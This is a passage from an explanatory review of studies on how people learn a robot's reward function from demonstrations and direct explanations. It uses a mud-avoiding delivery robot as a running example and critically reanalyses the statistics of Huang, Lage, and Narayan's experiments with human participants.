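| Past the charger, then across a narrow strip of mud | 10 | 1 | yes | −10 − 3 + 3.5 = −9.5 |
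| Past the charger, then round the mud | 14 | 0 | yes | −14 + 3.5 = −10.5 |

A person who knows all three weights exactly, but thinks only of going through the mud or round it, will predict the second route. Their regret is 2.5, larger than that of the person in the long-detour environment who was wrong about mud. They need to think of the third route, and another demonstration of how much the robot avoids mud would not help them do that.

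Some tests reveal more of this difficulty than others. Baker and colleagues offered participants two candidate paths, and Huang and colleagues offered four, so participants didn't have to come up with the right one themselves. Lee's participants had to show the robot's path on a new map. Someone who showed a wrong path may have had the wrong weights, or may have had the right weights but missed a route.

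There is some evidence that these are separate abilities. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches a machine's, and tried them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components. Sanneman calls them feature alignment, meaning that the person's features and weights resemble the machine's, and policy alignment, meaning that the person and the machine would act alike under a given reward function. The analysis doesn't show which of the two causes more wrong predictions, but it suggests that a single score for "understanding the reward" can hide the difference between them.

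### Why not just state the weights?

If people make so many errors when inferring the delivery robot's weights from demonstrations, the robot could display the weights on a screen instead. People would see the exact value of m at once, without needing a demonstration on a 101-square stretch of mud. As far as inference goes, this would work better than demonstrations.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) provides the best evidence for telling people the reward directly. It compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward function, using reward functions of differing complexity and testing participants' understanding in several ways. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. This counts against Lee and colleagues' doubt, mentioned earlier, that stating the reward would be enough, at least if "enough"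 means that people understand the reward.

In the same experiments, reward functions with more features led to a higher workload and poorer understanding, and full or nearly full information about the reward also went with a higher workload. Direct information supported understanding best, followed by abstractions of the reward. The abstractions went with a lower workload, and participants rated them more favourably when the reward was complex. Sanneman's thesis describes experiments that also varied how many tasks people performed at once while receiving the explanation. Its conclusion is similar: complete information helps people understand but makes them work harder, and which abstraction is good depends on the domain and the user. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat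 this trade-off as a general problem in designing explanations.

For the delivery robot, an abstraction might be "it will go up to three steps out of its way to avoid each square of mud". This gives the same information about mud as the scaled weights from Lee and colleagues' work, −0.64 and −0.21, but someone looking at a map can use it straight away because some of the planning is already done.

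Who the explanation is for also matters. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), an earlier proposal for such experiments, was about people who know the true reward function, which the robot tries to infer from them. They can compare the robot's weights with what they wanted, while a passenger in a self-driving car has nothing to compare them with.

The car in Huang and colleagues' study shows how badly a car's weights could mislead a passenger. Its weights were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. The −64 applies to closeness to the other car, and a passenger who saw it next to the rest would surely expect an extremely timid driver. But Huang and colleagues chose these weights to describe a car that is not overly cautious about other cars. The −64 is hard to interpret because closeness is a bell-shaped function of the other car's position, added up over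 the whole trajectory, while the other four features run from 0 to 1. A passenger can't tell a cautious car from a bold one by its weights without knowing how large each feature gets in ordinary traffic.

Reward numbers that are more concrete than weights can also fail to help people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people on their understanding of a program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the program expected, some saw maps of where it focused its attention, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the control group. This is indirect evidence, because expected rewards are not weights, but it suggests that people need some help to connect a reward with what is happening on the screen.

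Demonstrations might provide that connection. An exact learner that already has the weights gains nothing from a demonstration, because it can work out the route itself. People who have the weights apparently do gain something, judging by the 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan. If so, the demonstrations probably helped them to plan or showed them what the features amount to in practice, since they had no weights left to infer. Lee's thesis also compares demonstrations with direct explanations of the reward, and *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) considers the two together.

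An experimenter could use the same reasoning to find out where people go wrong. One group would be shown the weights on a screen, another would have to infer them from demonstrations, and both would then draw the robot's route on new maps. If the first group understands the weights, its errors are planning errors. If the second group makes more errors, the difference roughly measures how much error comes from inferring the weights. This estimate is probably too low, because each demonstration is also a worked example of planning, which the first group doesn't get. Comparing the first group with a third that gets both the weights and the demonstrations would show how much those examples help.

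## Does teaching improve when the robot assumes an imperfect learner?

When a robot chooses which examples to show people, it can allow for their tendency to forget examples or overlook small differences. Huang and colleagues tested whether this helps. They created several models of an imperfect passenger, computed a teaching sequence for each model, and compared how well real people learned from each sequence.

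The study first appeared at a conference in 2017, and Huang and colleagues published a journal version in *Autonomous Robots* in 2019. A chapter of Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), retells the study, drawing on both versions. The thesis gives the same results for the experiments with people and adds simulations of what happens when the robot's model of the learner is wrong.

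### Learning as updating a belief

The learner in these models has a list of candidate weights and a belief about how likely each candidate is. After watching the robot's optimal trajectories in n environments, ξ*₁ to ξ*ₙ, the learner updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

P(w | ξ*₁, …, ξ*ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ*₁ | w) × … × P(ξ*ₙ | w)

P(w) is the learner's belief before the first example. The teacher looks for the environments that maximize the learner's final belief in the true weights, P(w* | ξ*₁, …, ξ*ₙ).

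The learner's conclusion depends on P(ξ* | w), the probability the learner assigns to the observed trajectory if the robot has weights w. For an exact learner, this probability is 1 if no other trajectory scores higher under w, and 0 otherwise. A single example with probability 0 under w therefore permanently reduces the learner's belief in w to zero. If all candidate weights start out equally likely, those not ruled out remain equally likely.

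### Two ways of being imprecise

To model an imperfect learner, Huang and colleagues use a distance d between the trajectory the learner saw, ξ*, and the trajectory that would have been optimal under the candidate weights, ξ_w. If d is small, the candidate almost explains what the robot did. They consider two ways in which a learner might respond to this distance:

- Deterministic effect: P(ξ* | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.
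- Probabilistic effect: P(ξ* | w) ∝ e^(−λd).

A deterministic learner keeps a candidate if the distance is within a margin of error τ and discards it otherwise. A probabilistic learner never fully discards a candidate but believes in it less as the distance grows, and λ sets how quickly that belief falls.

One way to measure the distance is by reward:

d = w·φ(ξ_w) − w·φ(ξ*)

This distance is the regret the robot's trajectory would have if w were the true weights. The exact learner is deterministic and uses this distance with τ = 0.

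The learners interpret the delivery robot's short detour differently. The table shows how each one judges four possible values of m, the mud penalty in steps. The values of τ and λ are illustrative.

| m | Best route under m | Reward distance | Exact learner | Deterministic, τ = 0.5 | Probabilistic, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight | 2 | rules it out | rules it out | 0.02 |
| 1.9 | straight | 0.1 | rules it out | keeps it | 0.82 |
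| 3 (true value) | round the mud | 0 | keeps it | keeps it | 1 |
| 10 | round the mud | 0 | keeps it | keeps it | 1 |

Suppose these four values are the only candidates and each learner starts by treating them as equally likely. In its second demonstration, the robot drives through the mud to avoid a four-step detour. All three learners then give m = 10 a probability of zero or close to it. The exact learner is certain that m is 3, the true value. The deterministic learner can't distinguish 1.9 from 3, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The probabilistic learner gives 3 a probability of 0.54.

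Both imperfect learners need a clearer example. If the robot takes eight extra steps to avoid three squares of mud, a learner can see that m = 1.9 is a poor explanation, because a robot with that penalty would lose 2.3 points by doing so. A teacher who assumed an exact learner would have had no reason to give this third demonstration, but after it the deterministic learner is certain that m is 3 and the probabilistic learner is 99% sure.

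### What looks similar to a passenger?

Measuring distance by reward assumes that people confuse trajectories that score about the same. They might instead confuse trajectories that look about the same. For this case, Huang and colleagues use a Euclidean distance:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(w) − s*_t‖

Here s*_t is the robot's position at time t, s_t(w) is where it would have been under the weights w, and T is the number of time steps. The distance is the average gap between the two positions.

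The two measures can disagree. Suppose the detour in the short-detour environment runs one square to the side of the straight route, and a robot that arrives early waits at the destination. The two routes are then 1.1 squares apart on average. This gap is the same for m = 0 and m = 1.9, since a robot with either penalty would drive straight. A learner who can see a gap of that size rules out both values, even though the two routes score almost the same under m = 1.9. The same learner would find this harder on a road, where a small change in a car's weights may move its path by only a few centimetres.

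The third and crudest distance sorts trajectories into strategies, such as merging in front of another car or merging behind it. The distance is zero if two trajectories follow the same strategy and infinite if they don't. A learner who uses this distance sees no difference between a car that merges just behind another and one that merges behind it with a large gap. Because the distance is always zero or infinite, a probabilistic learner behaves the same as a deterministic one, so the two effects and three distances give five imperfect learners instead of six.

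The probabilistic learner with the reward distance has the same mathematics as maximum entropy IRL, a well-known algorithm for machines that learn from people. That algorithm assumes that the demonstrator makes errors and the learner doesn't, whereas here the robot is always optimal and the learner is imprecise. The match is exact only if the probabilities of all the trajectories in an environment add up to 1. Huang and colleagues didn't scale the probabilities to add up to 1 because doing so made very little difference to their results. It would make some difference for the delivery robot. In the table above, m = 3 and m = 10 explain the detour equally well, but in Baker and colleagues' model, where the probabilities add up to 1, the detour favours m = 10.

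### Choosing the examples

Huang and colleagues chose the examples greedily. For every available environment, their algorithm works out what the car would do there and how much the learner's belief in w* would rise. It picks the environment with the largest rise, updates the learner's belief, and searches again. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help. In the thesis, the learner has 1,000 candidate weights drawn at random.

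For deterministic learners, there is a limit to how badly a greedy search can do. If all the candidates start out equally likely, the survivors stay equally likely, so the belief in w* is 1 divided by the number of survivors. Eliminating more wrong candidates therefore raises that belief. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it is shown, but earlier examples may already have eliminated some of them, so showing it later can never eliminate more. Because of this property, called submodularity, the 63% guarantee for Cakmak and Lopes's greedy search also applies to the number of candidates eliminated here.

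The 2017 paper states the argument using the probabilities of the wrong candidates, while Huang restates it using the number of candidates the learner has eliminated. Huang's version is safer because the probability of w* doesn't have diminishing returns. Suppose there are nine wrong candidates and an example eliminates four of them. If that example comes first, it raises the learner's belief in w* from 1/10 to 1/6. If an earlier example has already eliminated the other five, the same example raises the belief from 1/5 to 1.

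This also means that the guarantee is weaker than it seems. With 1,000 candidates, the best sequence might eliminate all 999 wrong ones and leave the learner certain. A greedy sequence that eliminated only 63% of them would leave the learner about 0.3% confident in the true weights. Greedy sequences often do much better than their worst case, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner identifies w*. The argument doesn't apply to probabilistic learners.

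The teacher also needs values for τ and λ. If τ is too large, almost any trajectory is close enough to fit almost any weights, and the learner can't be taught. If it is too small, one or two examples are enough. Huang and colleagues assumed that people lie somewhere in between and would benefit from several examples. For each learner they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Among the values for which the whole sequence raised the belief in w* by at least 0.1 over the first example alone, they chose the one that gave the most distinct examples. This is partly why the imperfect learners received more examples than the exact learner. They did not fit τ or λ to data from people.

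### Simulated passengers

The teaching took place on a simulated three-lane motorway. The robot car started in the middle lane and shared the road with one other car, whose lane, position and speed varied. This gave 21,216 environments in four classes.

| Class | Situation | The car's two strategies | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | must move right, with the other car in the right lane | merge in front or behind | 3,536 |
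| Braking | drives forward, with the other car ahead | stay behind or pass | 1,768 |
| Tailgating | drives forward, with the other car behind | speed up or change lanes | 1,768 |
| Other | can reach its goal without interacting with the other car | merge right or drive forward | 14,144 |

Two-thirds of the environments are in the last class, and they show little about how the car balances safety against efficiency. A passenger who rode through eight environments picked at random would see fewer than three informative ones on average, and about half the time would see no braking environment.

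Huang and colleagues first tried their sequences on simulated learners. They had one sequence for each of the five imperfect learners, one for the exact learner, and one of random environments. The algorithm chose a single example for the exact learner. The car's path can vary continuously, and each of the candidate weights would have produced a slightly different path in that environment. An exact learner detects every difference, so one lane change ruled out every candidate except w*. This result depends on the list of candidates being finite. Twice w* would have produced the same path, but a randomly sampled list is very unlikely to include it.

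The exact learner also learned w* fully from every other sequence, including the random one. Huang and colleagues take this to suggest that the exact learner is a poor model of people, because what people learn probably depends on which examples they see. The imperfect learners learned very little from the random sequence.

As expected, each simulated learner did best with the sequence designed for it. Nobody knows which model is closest to a real passenger, so it is more useful to compare how well each sequence worked for the other learners. The two sequences designed for learners with a Euclidean distance did best on this comparison. This gave some reason to expect them to work well with people, before any had taken part.

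### What people learned

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of six teaching sequences, five designed for the imperfect learners and one for the exact learner. Thirty people were excluded because they could not correctly name the car's two possible goals at the end, which left 161, or about 27 per sequence.

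The test consisted of six new environments, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each, two of the four trajectories followed one strategy and two followed the other. Participants picked one trajectory and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each of the four matched the car's driving style. The paper combines these answers into a confidence score, which is the participant's confidence in the trajectory they picked, made negative if the pick was wrong. A wrong pick with a confidence of 6 therefore scores −6, while one with a confidence of 2 scores −2.

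The score penalises confident errors, which makes sense because a passenger may act on a prediction. But a group could score higher either by predicting better or by being less confident. For example, if two people each get two of the six tests right, one who always reports a confidence of 6 averages −2, while one who always reports a confidence of 2 averages −0.67. Huang and colleagues report their statistical tests on this combined score and not on the number of correct picks, so their results don't distinguish better predictions from lower confidence.

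Participants scored highest with the sequence for the deterministic learner with a Euclidean distance, a model Huang and colleagues call approx*. They suggest that people keep a candidate in mind if it would have produced a similar-looking trajectory, and that people notice differences within a strategy, such as how closely a car passes another. Their evidence for preferring one distance over another is weak, however. An analysis of variance gave F(2, 163) = 2.69 and p = 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers conventionally look for less than 5%. Whether the learner was deterministic or probabilistic made no significant difference.

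The 163 degrees of freedom for error are also odd. That number must be smaller than the number of observations, but only 161 people remained, and some of them were in the exact-learner group. The analysis may have counted the group with the strategy distance twice, since it fills two of the six cells in the design.

In the main comparison, people taught with the approx* sequence scored significantly higher than those taught with the exact learner's sequence (p = 0.025). Most of the other imperfect learners did not lead to much better scores than the exact learner. Huang and colleagues conclude that allowing for imprecise reasoning helps if the teacher does it in the right way.

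The p-value overstates the evidence for this. The researchers picked the imperfect learner with the highest scores out of five, then tested it on those same scores. The best of five groups will usually have benefited from some luck, even if all five sequences teach equally well. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, would give 0.125. This is rather strict, because all five comparisons share the same exact-learner group and the simulations had already favoured the Euclidean distance. But the hypothesis did not specify which learner models would work, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison between approx* and the exact learner with new participants.

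The study also tested only one sequence of examples per learner model, all for one car with one set of weights. If a sequence happened to include an especially clear lane change, everyone in that group benefited from it. Recruiting more people would give a better estimate of how well people learn from that sequence, but it wouldn't show whether the learner model tends to produce good sequences. Testing that would require using the same models to choose examples for several cars with different weights.

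Seeing more examples is unlikely to be the only reason people taught with approx* did better. Huang and colleagues found no correlation between the number of examples in a sequence and how well people did (r = 0.03). This isn't strong evidence, though, because everyone in a group saw the same number of examples, and there were only a few groups to compare.

### Is choosing examples better than just driving around?

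Passengers see the car drive even if no one teaches them. To test whether teaching works better than this ordinary exposure, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random environments. The longest of the other sequences also had eight, so the random group saw at least as many examples as any other group.

People taught with approx* scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a study with about 28 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

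People taught with the single example chosen for an exact learner seem to have done worse than the random group. The earlier comparison therefore shows only that Approx* did better than a sequence that was apparently worse than no teaching at all. A robot that wrongly assumes an exact learner stops after one demonstration, and a passenger might learn more by riding along for a while.

A random sequence can be unusually good or bad, so Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, ranked them by how much they would teach an exact learner, and used the one in the middle. This may have done little to avoid an unusual sequence. In the simulations, the random sequence taught the exact learner everything. If that was the middle sequence, at least half of the 1,000 tied for first place, and some of those could have been much more helpful to people than others.

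### When people see only one strategy

Huang and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the scores when they looked at which strategies people had seen. Participants tended to do well on a test if they had seen the car use the correct strategy for that test. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither, apparently because they expected the car to always use the strategy they had seen.

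To measure this, the researchers counted "helpful" examples for each strategy. The count is the number of examples of that strategy in the sequence or, if there are none, minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. For instance, a sequence in which the car merges in front three times and never merges behind has a count of 3 for merging in front and −3 for merging behind. The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83.

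That is a very strong correlation, but it describes groups, not individuals. The printed p-value, 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, fits about 42 data points, the number that seven sequences with six tests each would give. If so, each point is the average score of a whole group on one test, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The researchers also designed the count after noticing the pattern and calculated the correlation from the same data, so it should be lower in a new sample. Huang, Held and colleagues had already said in an earlier workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that coverage was important alongside models of noisy inference, but the abstract came from the same research group and may not be independent evidence.

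The test format helps explain why seeing one strategy can be worse than seeing neither. Someone with no idea what the car will do has a one-in-four chance of picking the right trajectory. Someone convinced that the car always merges in front will choose between the two trajectories that do so, which gives them a one-in-two chance when merging in front is correct and no chance when merging behind is correct. Over both tests, they get as many right on average as someone who guesses, but they are probably more confident in their errors, which lowers their score.

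Showing people both strategies doesn't automatically help them in this test. Someone who knows that the car sometimes merges in front and sometimes behind, but can't tell when it will do which, is guessing, with a one-in-four chance of being right. If coverage does improve people's predictions, they must also be learning something about when the car uses each strategy.

### Adding coverage to the teaching sequence

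Huang and colleagues added a term for coverage to the teacher's objective:

maximise P(w* | ξ*₁, …, ξ*ₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown at least once)

The factor ν is 0 while another example would noticeably raise the learner's belief in w*. Once no example would, ν becomes 1 and the algorithm starts adding examples of strategies it hasn't yet shown, using the learner model to pick the most informative example of each. For instance, if a car's first few examples all showed it merging in front, the algorithm would add one in which the best action is to brake and merge behind.

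The researchers tested this on 63 new people and kept the data from 53. Some saw approx* with coverage. The others saw a random sequence with coverage, which had one random environment for each of the eight strategies in the table above. The researchers compared their scores with those of the earlier groups that had seen approx* or random examples without coverage.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
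| approx* against the exact learner | 0.025 |
| approx* against random | 0.23 |
| random with coverage against random | 0.159 |
| approx* with coverage against random | 0.049 |

Approx* with coverage scored highest of the four groups in the follow-up and was the only one that did significantly better than random examples, though by a very thin margin. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. None of the four comparisons in the table has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction.

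The overall test of coverage, which combines all four groups, has a different problem. The paper reports a marginal effect with F(1, 107) = 1.82 and p = 0.07, but an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be correct if 1.82 were a t statistic, in which case F should have been about 3.3. Huang's thesis has the same figures, so neither text shows whether the evidence that coverage helps was just short of the usual significance threshold or far from it.

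It is also unclear how much the learner model contributes once the sequence covers every strategy. Huang and colleagues argue that it is useful, because coverage led to a significant improvement over random examples with approx* (p = 0.049) but not without it (p = 0.159). But those two results don't show that the groups with and without approx* differ from each other. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison between them, and it doesn't report an effect for the learner model, although its overall analysis included that as a factor. It reports no interaction, meaning no sign that coverage helped more with approx* than with random examples.

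The follow-up had no group that saw the exact learner's example with coverage added. The exact learner's sequence may have taught people badly only because it had one example, which can show only one strategy. If it had done as well as approx* once examples of the missing strategies were added, a robot could keep the simpler learner model and just make sure to show every strategy it uses.

### When the learner model is wrong

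In the simulations described so far, the learners considered the same features as the car. Huang also simulated learners who overlooked one feature, either how sharply the car accelerates and brakes or how much it turns. The teaching worked much less well for them, and hardly any sequence could teach an exact learner who overlooked a feature.

For example, suppose a person doesn't know that the delivery robot has a battery, and sees it go two steps out of its way to recharge on a map without mud. No penalty for mud can explain this, so an exact learner would rule out every value of m, including the true one. A learner with a margin of two steps or more would tolerate the detour and keep them all. Half of the teaching examples for the simulated car posed this sort of problem, because the car's trajectory was not the best one according to its own weights when the overlooked feature was left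 out.

The sequence for approx* was slightly more robust than the others. When the simulated learners ignored acceleration, it was the most effective sequence, as it had been with real people. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, which would be understandable because they watched the car from above on a screen and couldn't feel it brake. The similar results offer some support for this, but other kinds of learner might produce the same ranking.

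Learners who considered one feature too many did as well as those with the right features, partly because Huang counted a learner as correct if it had the right trade-offs between the features the car really used, whatever it believed about the extra one. A real passenger who thinks the car uses an irrelevant feature may still make wrong predictions.

The values of τ and λ mattered a great deal. Huang changed them by a factor of two, so that the learners were either slower or quicker to give up a candidate than the teacher assumed. The slower learners ended with almost no belief in the true weights, whichever sequence they saw. The quicker ones learned well from any sequence designed for an imperfect learner with a reward or Euclidean distance, but still not from the random sequence or the exact learner's single example. A teacher who isn't sure how cautious people are should therefore err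 on the side of assuming they need more convincing. If that assumption is wrong, people see a few unnecessary examples, but assuming they need less convincing than they do can leave them with almost no idea of the car's weights.

Huang also compared the five imperfect learners with the participants. Each model predicts how likely a passenger should find each of the four trajectories in a test. These predictions correlated with the participants' average confidence ratings at only 0.34 to 0.40, far below the correlations in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, though the maze task was much simpler. The thesis gets closer to people's answers by assuming that they also compare each new situation with the examples they have seen.

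## Do people infer a reward at all, or copy what they saw?

The five imperfect learners in Huang and colleagues' driving study all infer weights, though less strictly than the exact learner. But a person can also predict a robot without thinking about rewards, by recalling the most similar situation they have seen and expecting the robot to do what it did then. A program that learns this way is called an imitation learner.

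To tell the two kinds of learner apart, we need a map where they predict different routes. Suppose two people have seen the delivery robot's usual two demonstrations and then get a map with a wider patch of mud.

| Map | Through the mud | Round the mud | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour (shown) | 4 steps, 1 mud square | 6 steps | goes round |
| Long detour (shown) | 4 steps, 1 mud square | 8 steps | drives through |
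| Wide patch (new) | 4 steps, 3 mud squares | 8 steps | goes round |

Someone who has inferred that m is between 2 and 4 expects the robot to go round the wide patch, because it would lose between 10 and 16 points by driving through and only 8 by going round. Someone who copies thinks the new map looks most like the long detour, because each route is as long as it was there, and so expects the robot to drive through, with a regret of 5.

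Copying can sometimes work better than inferring a reward. On the earlier map with a charger beside the mud, a person who knew all three weights predicted the wrong route because they didn't think of the best one. Someone who had seen the robot take the best route on a similar map could have predicted it from memory.

Some evidence suggests that people don't simply expect others to repeat themselves. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest open route, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. 94% of those who had seen two trips and 86% of those who had seen eight predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, whereas copying what they had seen would have led them to predict the old route. When the commuter took the old route, about half the participants explained it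 with words like "habit" or "routine". So people may also expect repetition because of what they believe about whoever they are watching, and some people might believe that robots act out of habit.

However, participants knew where the commuter was going and could see that the shortcut was shorter. They had to plan on the commuter's behalf, but they didn't have to infer a reward.

### Examples for the wrong learner

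In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a teacher picks examples for one kind of learner but a different kind receives them. They tried two learner models, using a teaching objective of the same form as Lee and colleagues'.

Their reward learner uses maximum entropy IRL to look for weights that would produce the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations, then plans from those weights. SCOT picks the examples for this learner, up to a fixed number of states. If SCOT has revealed every half-space before reaching that limit, it adds random demonstrations.

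Their imitation learner is a Gaussian random field, which treats each state as a point in a network and links states according to how similar they are. It knows the robot's action in the states it has seen, and fills in the others so that similar states get similar actions. If there are only two actions, coded 0 and 1, the probability of a set of actions is

P(actions) ∝ exp(−β · ½ Σ v(s, s')(a − a')²)

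where the sum runs over all pairs of states, v is the similarity of a pair, and β sets how strongly disagreements count. Two states with different actions lower the probability, and they lower it more if they are similar. The learner's estimate for an unseen state works out as the average of the other states' values, weighted by similarity.

For example, suppose the wide patch has a similarity of 0.6 to the long detour and 0.2 to the short one, and there are no other states. If driving through counts as 1 and going round as 0, the estimate for the wide patch is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the learner predicts the robot will drive through. The calculation doesn't use a reward, a goal, or where an action leads. To pick examples for this learner, the algorithm repeatedly adds the state that leaves the fewest errors on the states it hasn't shown.

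Lage and colleagues tried both learners on three simulated tasks:

- A 9×9 gridworld with five colours of square, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100.
- A small version of the arcade game PAC-MAN, with one food pellet and one ghost.
- A simulator of HIV treatment, in which a program sees six blood values and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

When each learner received examples chosen for it, the reward learner predicted more actions correctly in the gridworld, and the imitation learner did so in the other two tasks. In the gridworld, the imitation learner's input included the colours of neighbouring squares but not the rest of the map, so its predictions couldn't account for where a path would end.

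The choice of examples mattered more. The table shows how many actions in unseen states each learner predicted correctly from the sets of examples that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Imitation learner | Reward learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | imitation learner | 63% | 20% |
| Gridworld | reward learner | 24% | 91% |
| HIV | imitation learner | 89% | 44% |
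| HIV | reward learner | 76% | 91% |

Random guessing gets 20% in the gridworld, so the imitation learner's examples gave the reward learner essentially no help there. Lage and colleagues picked these sets because they showed the pattern clearly, so the table shows how much a mismatch can hurt performance, not how much it usually does. Their averages over 75 repetitions show the same pattern, with two exceptions. In PAC-MAN, the reward learner did about equally well with either set. In the HIV task, the imitation learner got many individual actions wrong with one of the reward learner's sets, but its treatments were still nearly as good overall.

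### How 147 people made their predictions

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk for the gridworld and HIV tasks. They left out PAC-MAN because they thought people would have more preconceptions about it. Each person did one task and saw one set of examples, either the imitation learner's or the reward learner's. In the gridworld, the examples were arrows on a coloured map. In the HIV task, they were bar charts of blood values under disguised names, labelled with the program's choice of treatment. After a quiz and three practice questions, each participant predicted nine actions.

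| Task | Saw the imitation learner's examples | Saw the reward learner's examples | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, the imitation learner's examples led to about one more correct answer out of nine (p < 0.001). In the gridworld, the choice made no significant difference (p = 0.24). (The paper reports that 39 people saw the reward learner's examples in the gridworld, but its test includes only 37.)

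Lage and colleagues asked people at the end how they had decided on each action. One researcher sorted the answers into imitation, IRL or neither, and another checked the result.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitation, usually by saying that they looked for the most similar chart. Only one person's answer suggested reasoning about rewards. Probably few others could have planned from a reward, because they would have needed to know how each treatment changes the blood values. One participant wasn't even sure whether a high bar was good or bad, and another wrote, "I basically gave up."

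In the gridworld, 27% of people gave answers that suggested IRL and 15% described imitation, while the rest were too vague to classify. A typical IRL answer was "The agent chooses the shortest path to the nearest blue square." This describes a goal rather than a set of weights, so it is closer to what people did in Baker and colleagues' mazes than to working out how heavily a robot's reward penalises mud. But a goal was enough to answer many of the questions, and people who gave IRL answers predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

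Some participants used features that the program didn't have. They thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that only colour mattered. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watching a program learn made a similar error. They thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward didn't include safety.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people may copy more in unfamiliar tasks. A related explanation is that people copy when they can't confidently infer a goal. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, tested this with slot machines that paid out tokens in three colours. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and participants had to learn which by watching a player who already knew. They could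 copy the player's recent choices, or infer the valuable colour and pick the machine most likely to pay it out. One machine was out of use on each trial, and which one varied, so the two strategies sometimes led to different choices.

People did some of both in a slot-machine task run by Charpentier and colleagues. The model that best predicted participants' choices relied more on goal inference when that was reliable and more on copying when it wasn't. The researchers found this in one group of 30 people, published their analysis plan, and then found it again in a second group. The peer-reviewed version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), reports the same result. That pattern would explain why people copied in the HIV task, where the goal was obscure, and often didn't in the gridworld, where the arrows led to blue squares. But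 participants in the slot-machine task were choosing for themselves and had only three possible goals to consider, so the task is less like predicting a robot.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

A more recent study, Rithika Narayan's Carnegie Mellon thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used the delivery robot's task. It is dated May 2025 and appeared online in August 2026. The thesis borrows two classroom techniques: self-explanation, in which students put their reasoning into words, and erroneous examples, in which they explain and correct a wrong answer. Narayan cites a 2012 study by McLaren and colleagues in which pupils learning decimals did better on a delayed test if they had corrected wrong answers.

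Participants learned to predict two robots, the delivery robot and one that could pick up a skateboard to make its steps cheaper. Abstract shapes replaced the mud, the charger and other objects. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and answered questions about the same maps in between, with feedback on their mistakes. Only the format of the questions differed:

- The control group drew the robot's route.
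- The self-explanation group drew the route and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right one and explained that too.

Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes people had made in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study. If most people who got a question wrong had drawn the same route, she used that one. Otherwise she looked for different routes that came from the same misconception, such as the belief that a mud square carries a smaller penalty than two steps.

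Thirty-nine people took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 of them took another 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Most of these predicted that the erroneous-example group would do best and the control group worst, and the other predicted that erroneous examples would take the most mental effort.

| Measure | p-value for a difference between the formats |
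|---|---|
| Correct routes, same day | 0.528 |
| Correct routes, next test | 0.873 |
| Regret, same day | 0.695 |
| Regret, next test | 0.927 |
| Change in correct routes between tests | 0.590 |
| Change in regret between tests | 0.234 |
| How much each question or its feedback improved understanding, as rated by participants | 0.252 |
| Mental effort, as rated by participants | 0.352 |

(The thesis gives these comparisons one degree of freedom, but three groups should have two. The p-values are correct for three groups, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

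The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest that erroneous examples and self-explanation improve retention. This is based on the average number of correct routes, which rose between the two tests in both of those groups and fell in the control group. But differences like these could easily arise by chance in groups of 8 to 12 people. Participants also had no further lessons between the tests, so better retention would explain why a group forgot less, but not why it improved. The study is also too small to show that the techniques don't work. Narayan estimates that it would have needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40.

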